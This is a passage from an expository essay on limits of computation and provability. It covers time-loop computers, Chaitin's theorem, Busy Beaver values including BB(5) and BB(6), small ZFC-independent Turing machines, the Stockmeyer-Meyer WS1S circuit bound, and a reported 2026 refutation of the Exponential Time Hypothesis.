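Such a loop could find proofs. Suppose it carries a string of 1,000 bits, and a computer checks whether the string is a valid derivation of some theorem. If it is, the computer sends it back unchanged. If not, the computer sends back the next string in numerical order, returning to the first string after the last. If any valid derivation exists, the only consistent outcome is that the loop contains one. If none exists, all 2^1000 strings are equally likely and the check fails. In both cases, one check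 gives the same result as an exhaustive search.

Aaronson and Watrous proved that if the size of these loops could grow only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, computers using them could solve exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. An ordinary computer can solve these problems with a similarly limited amount of memory, but it may need an enormous amount of time. Quantum computers with these loops could solve no more problems than ordinary computers with them. A loop would therefore get round the limit on operations in the cosmic budget, but not the limit on bits.

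Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, removed the restriction on size and found that the loops could then solve the halting problem. Their loop carries a record of the first part of a program's run, and the computer follows three rules:

- If the record shows the program halting, send it back unchanged.
- If the record is correct but the program has not yet halted, toss a coin. On heads, add one more step to the record. On tails, start the record again.
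- If the record contains an error, start it again.

If the program halts, the only consistent outcome is the complete record of its run. If it never halts, the record has no steps with probability 1/2, one step with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8, and so on. The user answers "halts" if the record shows the program halting, and "never halts" otherwise. With these loops, a computer could solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine could solve if it were given answers to the halting problem.

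No computable function limits how long the record of a halting program can be, so the loop needs unlimited memory. Aaronson and colleagues proved that with a computable limit on the record's average length, the loops could solve only problems that ordinary computers can solve given enough time.

Nobody knows whether closed timelike curves can exist. Creating one seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy density, and a definite answer would need a theory of quantum gravity. Even if they exist, Deutsch's rule for them may be wrong. Seth Lloyd and others have proposed a different rule, under which loops of unlimited size would compute nothing new unless one could also discard the runs that never end. The consistent outcome might also be one the programmer did not intend, such as the computer never turning on. Aaronson and colleagues do not mind if readers treat their result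 as evidence against closed timelike curves.

### Two meanings of "provable"

Logicians can object that Deutsch and Ord have confused proofs with people's ability to find them. Whether a statement has a formal derivation is a mathematical fact, like the absence of primes between 90 and 96, and doesn't depend on the laws of physics. ZFC would have the same theorems in a universe with time loops. If ZFC is consistent, its axioms still wouldn't prove its consistency there, even if everyone knew it was consistent.

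The objection is correct for this meaning of "provable". It counts against Ord's statement that in universes with different physics, different theorems would be provable "from a given set of axioms". If "provable" means that some physically possible process could establish the statement, provability obviously depends on physics. Aaronson makes a similar point in *Is "information is physical" contentful?*, where he agrees that information must be physically embodied to exist in the physical world but calls this a tautology.

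Deutsch replies to the logicians that it is arbitrary to choose a formal system that human brains can follow and declare that only its derivations are genuine proofs. If a physical process could establish a statement that had no such derivation, he would count that as a proof.

The two sides can therefore agree about which derivations exist and what each imaginary machine would do, but they disagree about whether the machine's answer should be called a proof. The dispute is partly about the word "proof", but it also raises a substantive question about evidence.

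An observer who concludes from receiving no signal that a program never halts has to trust both a theory of spacetime and that the computer never failed. Nobody could check the conclusion without a similar machine. A time loop would supply a short record of the program's run, but a program that halted much later could have begun the same way, so the record would convince only someone who already trusted the loop.

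Deutsch could reply that formal derivations also require trust in physical objects. Nobody has read all 13 million lines of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so we trust that computers checked it correctly. But anyone can recheck the proof on a different computer with different software. That is a good reason to keep a separate name for derivations, even if a well-tested machine of Deutsch's kind could also give us mathematical knowledge.

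Gödel's incompleteness theorem would hold even if mathematicians had unlimited atoms. *Mathematics Is Physical* (Wu, 2023) overstates how much provability depends on physics by tracing the theorem to the finite number of atoms in mathematicians and computers. Wu argues that proofs can be listed, whereas mathematical statements are too numerous to list. But statements of arithmetic are finite strings of symbols, so a machine can list them too.

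Under known physics, the two meanings differ in the opposite direction from Deutsch's examples. A logician would call a theorem provable from ZFC even if its shortest derivation were too long for anyone ever to store.

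## Which numbers can be written out, named or computed

A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states, so it can distinguish at most 2^B names for numbers. If dark energy is constant, the cosmological horizon limits any one computation to about 10^122 bits. Because 2 is about 10^0.301, a memory of that size has

2^(10^122) ≈ 10^(3.01 × 10^121)

possible states. There are 10^(10^122) whole numbers below 10^(10^122), counting 0. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that at most about one in 10^(7 × 10^121) of these numbers can have a name. Allowing shorter names as well would at most double that fraction. Almost every number in the range therefore has no name that would fit inside the cosmological horizon.

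This argument applies to one fixed notation at a time. Anyone could invent a notation that gives a particular number a short name, but recording what the name means would also take bits.

The argument limits how many numbers can have names, but not how large a named number can be. The expression 10^(10^(10^122)) fits on one line and names a number far beyond the range just described. Power notation gives short names to a few enormous numbers with a simple structure, but not to the vast majority of numbers between them.

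A collection can be too large to list even when each item in it is short enough to write out. Aaronson (2017), in *My Big Numbers talk at Festivaletteratura*, estimates that there are about 10^700 ways to fill the first page of a novel with intelligible English. Anyone could write out any one of those pages, but the universe has no room for all of them. By contrast, most numbers near 10^(10^122) are so long that the universe has no room to write out even one of them.

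### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

A computer program can serve as a name for whatever it prints. The Kolmogorov complexity of a number or a string of bits is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The complexity depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them.

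Most strings have no program much shorter than the string itself. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2^k of the n-bit strings can have a program that short. For k = 10, that is fewer than one string in a thousand.

Yet it is impossible to prove that any particular string is much more complex than the axioms used in the proof. Gregory Chaitin proved this in the early 1970s by adapting the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest whole number that nobody can specify in fewer than a billion words". That phrase seems to specify the number in fourteen words. *The Limits of Mathematics* (Chaitin, 1994) replaces the vague idea of specifying a number in words with a program that prints it.

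Suppose some axioms prove only true statements, and a program searches through all the proofs from them, shortest first, until it finds a proof that some specific string has complexity greater than n. The program then prints that string. It contains a proof checker for the axioms, which takes a fixed number of bits c, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is greater than c + log₂ n, the program is shorter than n bits, so it cannot print a string whose complexity is greater than n. The search therefore never succeeds, and the axioms cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than n.

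In Chaitin's version, axioms of N bits cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than N plus a constant. He found that the constant was 735 bits for a version of Lisp he had designed. A proof checker for ZFC needs only thousands of bits. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of more than 999,900 bits, but ZFC cannot prove that it exceeds even 100,000.

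Chaitin concludes that number theorists should sometimes adopt useful new axioms, as physicists adopt new laws. His theorem shows that some proofs need more axioms but not which ones to add, since a long list of useless axioms can contain many bits and still prove nothing of interest.

### The Busy Beaver numbers

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver numbers in 1962 as a simple example of something no program can compute. BB(n) is the most steps that any halting n-state Turing machine takes when started on a blank tape, with a 0 in every square. The following machine runs for as long as any two-state machine that halts.

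| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, enter B | Write 1, move left, enter B |
| B | Write 1, move left, enter A | Write 1, move right, halt |

The machine starts in state A, writes a 1 and moves right. In state B it writes a second 1 and moves left, back to the first 1. It then moves left two more squares, writing a third 1 on the blank square it crosses. There it writes a fourth 1, moves right and halts on its sixth step. Every other two-state machine either halts within six steps or runs for ever, so BB(2) = 6.

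No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine halts, one could compute BB(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt. Any number larger than BB(n) would also work, so the Busy Beaver numbers must eventually outgrow every computable function.

People can still work out individual values. BB(1) is 1, BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless", and Allen Brady published a proof of its value 20 years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that BB(5) was 47,176,870, the running time of a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the year before.

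### How BB(5) was settled

An online collaboration called bbchallenge proved Brady wrong in 2024 by determining the fifth Busy Beaver value. Tristan Stérin had started the collaboration two years earlier, and most of its contributors had no academic post. A contributor known as mxdys completed the proof in Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq, by combining the group's earlier work with new methods. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the result.

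Running a machine can show that it halts, if it does so soon enough, but showing that it never halts requires a proof. The collaboration had to determine whether each of the 16,679,880,978,201 possible five-state machines halts.

The proof first reduces this number to 181,385,789. It starts with an empty table of instructions and fills in an instruction only when the machine reaches it, so machines that differ only in instructions they never use count as one. Machines that differ only in the names of their states also count as one.

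The proof then applies programs called deciders, each of which recognizes one kind of behaviour. Most look for a set of situations, each consisting of the machine's state, its head position and the contents of its tape. The set must include the starting situation and no situation in which the machine halts, and every step from a situation in the set must lead to a situation in the set. If such a set exists, the machine never halts.

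Thirteen machines remained after all the deciders had run, and each needed its own proof. One of them begins to repeat itself only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

The main Coq proof has 27,274 lines and imports another 10,553. Coq can check it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121-line file that states the theorem and defines its terms.

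Aaronson (2024), in *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870*, explains that the champion repeatedly applies a rule to a number x, starting from 0. If x is a multiple of 3, the next number is (5x + 18)/3. If x leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, the next number is (5x + 22)/3. If the remainder is 2, the machine halts. The numbers run 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. The machine uses most of its 47 million steps to carry out this arithmetic one square at a time.

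### BB(6) and the Antihydra

BB(6) is too large to write out. The best lower bound, which mxdys found in June 2025, needs a notation for towers of powers. Let 10↑↑k mean a tower of k tens, so that 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the current champion runs for about

10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.1))

steps, where 10↑↑8.1 lies between towers of eight and nine tens. That number is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third.

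A tower of four tens already exceeds 2^(10^122), the number of possible states of a memory of 10^122 bits. No computer that size could run the champion step by step until it halted, even with unlimited time. Researchers know that it halts because they can prove what its steps accomplish. In a comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Shawn Ligocki explains that the five-state champion and the recent six-state champions each compute a function, check a remainder, and then either halt or repeat. The function is roughly multiplication for the five-state champion, exponentiation for the six-state champion of 2022, and building a tower for the current one.

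This gives BB(6) a lower bound. Finding its exact value would also require proving that every six-state machine that runs longer never halts. One known obstacle is a six-state machine called Antihydra, which produces a sequence of numbers starting from 8. If a number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

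The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a famously difficult problem. The Collatz rule halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. The conjecture is that repeating this eventually leads from any positive whole number to 1.

Antihydra almost certainly never halts. Suppose we keep a score, adding 2 for every even number and subtracting 1 for every odd one, so that the machine halts if the score falls below 0. If odd and even numbers were as random as coin tosses, the chance p that the score would ever fall by 1 from its current value would satisfy

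p = 1/2 + p³/2,

because the next number is either odd, which lowers the score at once, or even, after which the score has to fall by 3. The solution is p ≈ 0.618. The sequence has already run long enough that the score would have to fall by 1,073,720,885. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of that at about 5 × 10^(−224,394,395). But the sequence is not random, and nobody had proved that the score stays above 0 by October 2026.

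Researchers call machines like Antihydra "Cryptids". By a similar argument, one six-state Cryptid has about a 2/5 chance of halting, so its outcome is less predictable than Antihydra's.

Researchers made rapid progress on the other undecided machines in 2026, partly with AI. The number of machines settled rose sharply in September, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) credits AI solvers with much of the rise. About 1,214 six-state machines remained undecided when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. By 30 October 2026, mxdys's list had 608, counting equivalent machines once.

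Some of this work explains how machines behave without deciding whether they halt. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that simulates a machine, looks for patterns on its tape, uses the AI model Gemini to propose arithmetic rules that summarize many steps at once, and then proves the rules in Lean. The system found and proved new rules for eleven six-state machines. Each machine halts if and only if a Collatz-like sequence reaches a certain kind of value, and nobody knows whether any of the machines halts. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call all eleven Cryptids, though the Busy Beaver community reserves the term for problems it considers truly difficult. If they are Cryptids, this work has clarified what makes BB(6) hard and found more obstacles to solving it.

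### A machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle

A Turing machine can search for counterexamples to a conjecture and halt if it finds one. Researchers have built a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia described a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. That November Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the hypothesis, which implies that Shunia's machine never halts.

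The same idea produces a machine that searches ZFC's derivations for a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZFC cannot prove that it never halts.

If the machine has n states and ZFC proves that BB(n) equals a specific number k, then ZFC can also prove that the machine never halts, by following it for k steps and showing that it has not halted by then. But ZFC cannot prove that the machine never halts, so it proves no statement of the form "BB(n) = k". The same holds for every larger n, because a machine with more states can do whatever a smaller one can. Stronger axioms could settle whether this machine halts, but one could then build another that searches those axioms for a contradiction.

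A straightforward design for such a machine would need millions of states, so the difficulty is making it small. Yedidia (2015), in *A relatively small Turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory*, reached 340,943 states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in a paper of the same title, reduced this to 7,910. Their machine tested a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of searching directly for a contradiction. The argument that ZFC could not settle the statement relied on a result whose proof Friedman had not published. Stefan O'Rear soon removed that dependence with a smaller machine that searches for contradictions.

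The table lists some of the later records from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

| Date | States | Designer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| July 2025 | 549 | Andrew Wade |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

Aaronson used the figure 549 in his 2025 lecture on how much mathematics is knowable. The 254-state and 215-state machines both have formal proofs in Rocq, which their designers or colleagues produced with Claude.

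ZFC can determine BB(5), because the Coq proof uses no method that ZFC lacks. The smallest n for which ZFC cannot determine BB(n) is therefore between 6 and 215. The upper bound comes from the smallest suitable machine that people and AI systems have designed so far, and the true threshold could be much lower.

### What a reasoner with a limited memory can determine

A similar argument applies to any physical reasoner. Suppose its axioms and methods fit into a program of B bits. Given n, the program prints a name for BB(n) in a notation from which a machine could work out the number, given enough time. (Without this condition, it could simply print "BB(n)".)

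We can then build a Turing machine that uses one state per bit to write the B-bit program on its tape, and about log₂ n states to write n. Another c states, a fixed number, would run the program, compute the number it names, and count past that number before halting. The machine would have about B + log₂ n + c states in total. If n were at least that large and the program's answer were correct, a machine with at most n states would halt after more than BB(n) steps. This is impossible, so the program must fail for every such n.

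With B = 10^122, log₂ n is only about 405, so no computer limited to 10^122 bits, including any data it takes in while running, could determine BB(n) for n much above 10^122.

A reasoner will usually fail much earlier. Aaronson counts (4n + 1)^(2n) Turing machines with n states, or about 2^4192 for n = 215. About 4,200 bits are therefore enough to specify the 215-state machine, including the axioms it searches. More memory would not help a reasoner who uses only ZFC to determine BB(215). The reasoner would need new axioms and good reasons to believe them.

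The argument above rules out any correct answer from a fixed program that receives no other information, even a lucky guess. But a reasoner that tosses coins can guess correctly, because the tosses add information that was not in its program. Its chance of success roughly halves with every extra bit it has to guess.

For small n, that chance is not negligible. There are 25^12, or about 6 × 10^16, six-state machines by Aaronson's count, so someone who picked one at random would have at least one chance in 25^12 of picking the true champion. They could then correctly name BB(6) as the number of steps it takes, but they would not know that they were right. Running machines for long enough would in principle expose any wrong value of BB(n), but it could never confirm the right one, because a machine that had not yet halted might still halt later.

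A correct guess could be very useful if the reasoner adopted it as an axiom. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Oscar Cunningham observed that if ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic could prove this when given the true value of BB(n), where n is the number of states in a machine that searches ZFC for contradictions. The derivation would be valid, but the reasoner would have only as much reason to believe its conclusion as it had to believe the guess.

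A reliable method gives correct answers without depending on luck. For any fixed B, no method that fits in B bits is reliable for every n.

### Whether anyone will know BB(6)

None of these theorems rules out proving the value of BB(6). In his 2024 post, Aaronson called whether humans would ever know that value "a fair question", and joked that artificial superintelligences could worry about BB(6) and God about BB(7). The abstract of his 2025 lecture left open whether the value would be found by "us or our AI successors".

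Aaronson had conjectured that ZFC could not determine BB(20). After the new bound on BB(6) in June 2025, he suggested that ZFC might already be unable to determine BB(7), BB(8) or BB(9). When a reader proposed BB(6), he left that conjecture to others. He said he had no real idea where the threshold was, but thought the new bound was a reason to lower his guess. The bound is only weak evidence, though, because a machine can run for an enormous time and still have a short proof that it halts.

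Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), and they note that such predictions have a long history. The ones about BB(4) and BB(5) were wrong. Their prediction has firmer grounds than Brady's, because he could only suspect that some five-state machine encoded a very hard problem, whereas researchers have found several six-state machines that do. Settling most of these machines would not be enough to prove BB(6)'s value, since a single undecided one could be the champion.

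## A decision problem that needs a computer larger than the universe

No program can compute every Busy Beaver number, however long it runs. Other problems are physically out of reach even though a program could solve them given enough time. In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic*, Stockmeyer and Meyer (2002) prove that one such problem is deciding whether sentences in a language called WS1S are true. Any Boolean circuit that correctly decides every sentence of 610 symbols has more than 10^125 gates. The proof first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis.

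### The language WS1S

WS1S is short for "weak monadic second-order theory of one successor". Its sentences are about the whole numbers, starting from 0, and finite sets of them. Small letters stand for numbers and capitals for finite sets. A sentence can compare two numbers, add a fixed amount to a number (as in a + 4), and place a number in a set. It can combine such statements using "and" (∧), "or", "not", "implies" (⇒), "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). It cannot multiply, or add one variable to another. For example,

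∀A ∃b ∀a (a ∈ A ⇒ a < b)

has 15 symbols and means that for every finite set A, some number b is larger than all of A's members. This is true. The sentence

∃A (0 ∈ A ∧ ∀a (a ∈ A ⇒ a + 1 ∈ A))

is false, because a set that contained 0 and the successor of each of its members would be infinite.

J. Richard Büchi and Calvin Elgot showed around 1960 that a mechanical procedure can decide every such sentence. A finite set can be written as a string of bits, with a 1 in each position whose number belongs to the set. The procedure turns a formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads these strings once and accepts those that make the formula true. An automaton for "there exists" can have several possible next states at each step, because the set that must exist is not part of its input. Before applying "not", the procedure must convert this automaton into one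 with a single possible next state at each step, which can turn s states into 2^s. Sentences that alternate between "for all" and "there exists" require this conversion repeatedly, so the number of states can grow like a tower of powers. Meyer proved in 1972 that no procedure avoids this kind of growth.

That result is about sentences that get longer without limit, and it leaves open whether short ones are easy. In *The Inherent Computational Complexity of Theories of Ordered Sets*, Meyer (1975) considers the objection that theorems about infinite collections don't matter because people care about only finitely many sentences. He replies that the proofs of such theorems often contain enough information to calculate how hard a finite problem is. His example is an early version of the WS1S theorem, with 616 symbols and 10^123 operations.

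To get a figure for sentences of one fixed length, Stockmeyer and Meyer count gates instead of steps. Their alphabet has 63 symbols, including a blank for padding shorter sentences. Each symbol fits in six bits, so a 610-symbol sentence becomes 3,660 input bits.

### Why no small circuit exists

The proof starts by counting the functions that take 430 bits and return one bit. There are 2^430 possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^430) functions. Any of them can be computed by a circuit made only of NAND gates, which output 0 when both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. To describe a circuit with 2^420 NAND gates, we state where each gate gets its two inputs. This takes about 420 bits per input, or about 840 × 2^420 ≈ 2^429.7 bits in total. There are at most about 2^(2^429.7) such circuits, which is fewer than the number of functions, so some functions must need more than 2^420 NAND gates.

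We can list the functions in dictionary order of their output tables and call the first one that no circuit of 2^420 NAND gates computes f. Although f is hard to compute, a WS1S sentence can easily state that f(x) = 1 for any 430-bit input x. In outline, the sentence means: "There is a function F with F(x) = 1 that no circuit of 2^420 NAND gates computes, although such circuits compute every function before F in the list."

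Finite sets make this description possible. One set represents a function by containing a number for each input on which the function returns 1. Two more represent a circuit by recording where each gate gets its inputs, and another records the output of every gate during one run. The sentence expresses the number 2^420 using a set whose members form a pattern that counts upwards in binary, and identifies the point at which the 421st binary digit first becomes 1.

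Stockmeyer and Meyer also found ways to save space, such as rewriting a formula so that a part needed several times appears only once. The part of the sentence about the existence of a circuit takes at most 397 symbols. The whole sentence fits in 610 symbols, of which 133 are digits that encode x.

Suppose a circuit with at most 2^417 gates could decide whether any given 610-symbol sentence is true. We could put a circuit of no more than about 2 × 10^11 gates in front of it to turn x into the encoded sentence "f(x) = 1". Together, the two circuits would compute f. But f needs more than 2^420 NAND gates, and five NAND gates can replace any two-input gate, so f needs more than 2^420/5 = 1.6 × 2^417 gates of any kind. The two circuits together have fewer than that, so the supposed circuit cannot exist. Deciding these sentences therefore takes more than 2^417 gates, or about 3.4 × 10^125.

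This argument is related to Chaitin's argument from the Berry paradox, but uses circuit size in place of program length. The proof doesn't depend on how the circuit works internally, so it applies to every possible design.

### Circuits that sometimes make mistakes

A circuit might need fewer gates if it could use random bits and sometimes give wrong answers. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a randomized circuit that answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every sentence would still need more than 10^125 gates for sentences of 614 symbols.

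This follows from running about 70,000 copies of the circuit with separate coin tosses and taking the majority verdict. For any one string of 614 symbols, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than 1 in 63^614. There are 63^614 such strings, so the expected number of wrong verdicts across all of them is less than one. At least one set of coin tosses must therefore give no wrong verdicts. Fixing those tosses in the circuit produces one that never errs and is about 70,000 times as large as the original. A circuit that never errs at this length needs more than 10^130 gates, so the original must have had more than 10^125.

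### Comparing gates with the cosmic budget

Stockmeyer and Meyer aimed for 10^125 gates because roughly that many protons, tightly packed, would fill a universe with a radius of 20 billion light years. Cosmologists now put the radius of the observable universe at about 46 billion light years, which would hold about 7 × 10^125 protons. One more symbol is enough to exceed this, since their formula gives more than 10^127 gates for 611 symbols. Around this length, each extra symbol multiplies the minimum number of gates by about ten on average. By the same formula, applied in a comment under Lipton and Regan's blog post *P=NP* (2017), 564 symbols require about 10^80 gates, or one for every atom in the observable universe.

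A real computer can use the same gate many times, so it would not need 10^125 gates. But if it runs a fixed sequence of operations, each computing one bit from two, it needs at least as many operations as the smallest circuit has gates. That number exceeds both Lloyd's total of 10^120 operations for the universe so far, which includes reversible operations, and Gurses's limit of 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations for the whole future.

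A machine that uses its earlier results to decide where to look next may need fewer steps than this. Stockmeyer and Meyer cite a theorem that a circuit can reproduce T steps of a Turing machine with at most about T log T gates. When T is near 10^123, the logarithm is about 400. Ignoring a constant factor that depends on the machine, 3.4 × 10^125 gates could then correspond to slightly less than 10^123 steps, which is close to Gurses's limit. Adding three or four more symbols would again put the number of steps well above that limit.

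An error-free reversible computer with unlimited time could exceed both totals. The theorem does not rule out such a machine, because it sets a minimum number of gates, not a minimum amount of memory.

It also does not cover quantum computers. A circuit that tosses coins can be converted into an ordinary circuit that is not much larger, but nobody knows how to do the same for every quantum circuit. The ordinary circuit might need exponentially more gates. The counting argument still works for quantum circuits, and it shows that the number of quantum gates must eventually grow exponentially with the length of the sentences. Stockmeyer and Meyer had not tried to calculate the number for any particular length, but they thought it could be done, perhaps for sentences with thousands of symbols.

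### One device for every sentence

The theorem concerns a single circuit that must judge all the sentences. A circuit that judges one sentence needs only a gate that always gives the right answer, and a person may be able to find that answer with a short proof. The theorem does not address how long the proof of one sentence can be.

The theorem also leaves open how many of the sentences are hard, which Stockmeyer and Meyer call an important and wide-open question. If a circuit gives the wrong answer for a few sentences, adding a table of the right answers corrects it. They use this to show that a circuit with up to 10^121 wrong answers must still have at least 10^124 gates. But there are about 10^1098 strings of 610 symbols, so 10^121 mistakes could be a negligible fraction.

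Many useful WS1S sentences can be decided in practice. A program called MONA does this by building automata, and engineers have used it to check hardware designs and software. It can handle some sentences much longer than 610 symbols because their structure keeps the automata small.

A known algorithm can in principle decide every sentence of WS1S, and it works in practice on many sentences we care about. But no ordinary computer built within the universe's physical limits could be relied on to decide every sentence of a few hundred symbols.

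### Exhaustive search is not a lower bound

Many claims that a problem is infeasible rest on much weaker grounds. A common one concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must hold, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". For example,

(v₁ or not v₂ or v₃) and (v₄ or not v₂ or not v₅)

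is true whenever v₂ is false. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. Kreinovich and Kosheleva, in *What Is Computable?*, note that trying them all would take longer than the lifetime of the universe when n is about 300. With 400 variables there are about 2.6 × 10^120 combinations, which is roughly the cosmic budget.

This shows that exhaustive search would fail, but another method might succeed. If each clause contains only two variables, the number of combinations is the same, yet a standard method solves the problem in time proportional to the length of the formula. 3-SAT also has a method faster than exhaustive search, a randomized one that Uwe Schöning published in 1999. It takes about (4/3)^n steps for n variables, or about 10^50 for 400 variables.

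Computer scientists often argue that no method could be dramatically faster by relying on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. A stronger version, SETH, is the conjecture that exhaustive search is close to the best possible method when clauses can be long.

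The evidence for ETH was largely that nobody had refuted it. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch reproduces notes from two years earlier in which his reasons for believing it were his own opinion and the fact that many people had looked for a faster method without success. He acknowledged that the failed attempts were not mathematical evidence.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

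In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both results have formal proofs in Lean.

Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time is 2 raised to a power of at most a constant times

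n × (log log n)/√(log n).

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards 0 as n grows. For any constant c > 0, the algorithm therefore takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, which contradicts ETH. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too.

But the fraction shrinks so slowly that the algorithm is useless for any formula that could physically exist. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every combination of values unless the number of variables or clauses reaches 2^131071, or about 10^39456. A formula of that size would not fit inside the cosmological horizon.

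Even if true, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) would not show that a problem with 400 variables is infeasible, because it does not specify the constant c in its minimum of 2^(cn) steps for n variables. If c were 0.01, the minimum for 400 variables would be 16 steps.

The refutation mainly affects claims about how running times grow.

| Claim | What it relied on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Judging all 610-symbol WS1S sentences takes more than 10^125 gates | A proof | Unaffected |
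| Every method for 3-SAT takes exponential time | ETH itself | False |
| Finding the largest fully connected group in a network takes exponential time | ETH | Unsupported, but may be true |
| Finding a perpendicular pair among n vectors takes about n² steps | SETH | Unsupported, but may be true |
| No method solves every problem in NP in polynomial time | The conjecture that P ≠ NP | Open |

Fortnow stresses that a claim derived from ETH or SETH may be true even if the hypothesis is false. He adds that the new algorithm does not improve on the best methods for the Travelling Salesman problem (finding the shortest route through n cities), which still take roughly 2^n steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain from the new algorithm disappears.

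Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker conjecture, that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. This would be consistent with the new algorithm, but it is unproven, as ETH was. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) reports that P versus NP was also still unsolved in late November.

### What has been proved about problems in NP

The lower bounds proved for problems in NP are tiny compared with the bound for WS1S. In 2002, Stockmeyer and Meyer reported that the best such bounds for unrestricted circuits were no more than about 3n gates for n input bits, which is about 11,000 gates for 3,660 bits.

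An OpenAI model improved on this kind of result in November 2026 by proving a lower bound for checking whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the bound grows as n times a power of log n, the first for a problem of this kind to grow faster than n. The bound appeared in a paper about matrix multiplication, and two outside mathematicians noticed its importance. It could never be enormous, because sorting the list solves the problem quickly. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) lists the exact power as unknown.

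The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. The proofs show that the size of such circuits for computing the permanent of an n × n table of numbers must grow faster than any fixed power of n. Researchers had long considered this a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP, but it does not settle how many Boolean gates 3-SAT needs, and nobody has proved that 3-SAT with 400 variables is beyond the cosmic budget.

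## How axioms and abbreviations change the length of a proof

A theorem whose proofs are all too long for the universe in one formal system can have a short proof in another. Gödel's method of writing sentences about themselves gives an extreme example. Let G be the sentence

"This sentence has no ZFC proof shorter than 10^130 symbols."

A proof of that length would not fit in the roughly 10^122 bits available inside the cosmological horizon. To write G in the language of set theory, one constructs a formula that describes how to build a string of symbols that is the formula itself.

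If ZFC is consistent, G is true. Suppose G were false. Then some string p of fewer than 10^130 symbols would be a ZFC proof of G. ZFC can reproduce any finite calculation, including the check of p, so it would also prove that p is a proof of G, and therefore that G is false. ZFC would then prove both G and its negation, which would make it inconsistent.

ZFC can prove G because only finitely many strings have fewer than 10^130 symbols. A derivation could check each of these more than 2^(10^130) strings and show that none is a proof of G. Shorter derivations exist, but since G is true, none of them has fewer than 10^130 symbols.

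If we add the axiom that ZFC is consistent, the argument that G is true becomes a proof of G. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) sketches the general version in a few lines. The number 10^130 appears in the proof of G only as a numeral, so replacing it with 10^(10^130) would barely lengthen that proof, while the shortest proof in ZFC alone would become vastly longer.

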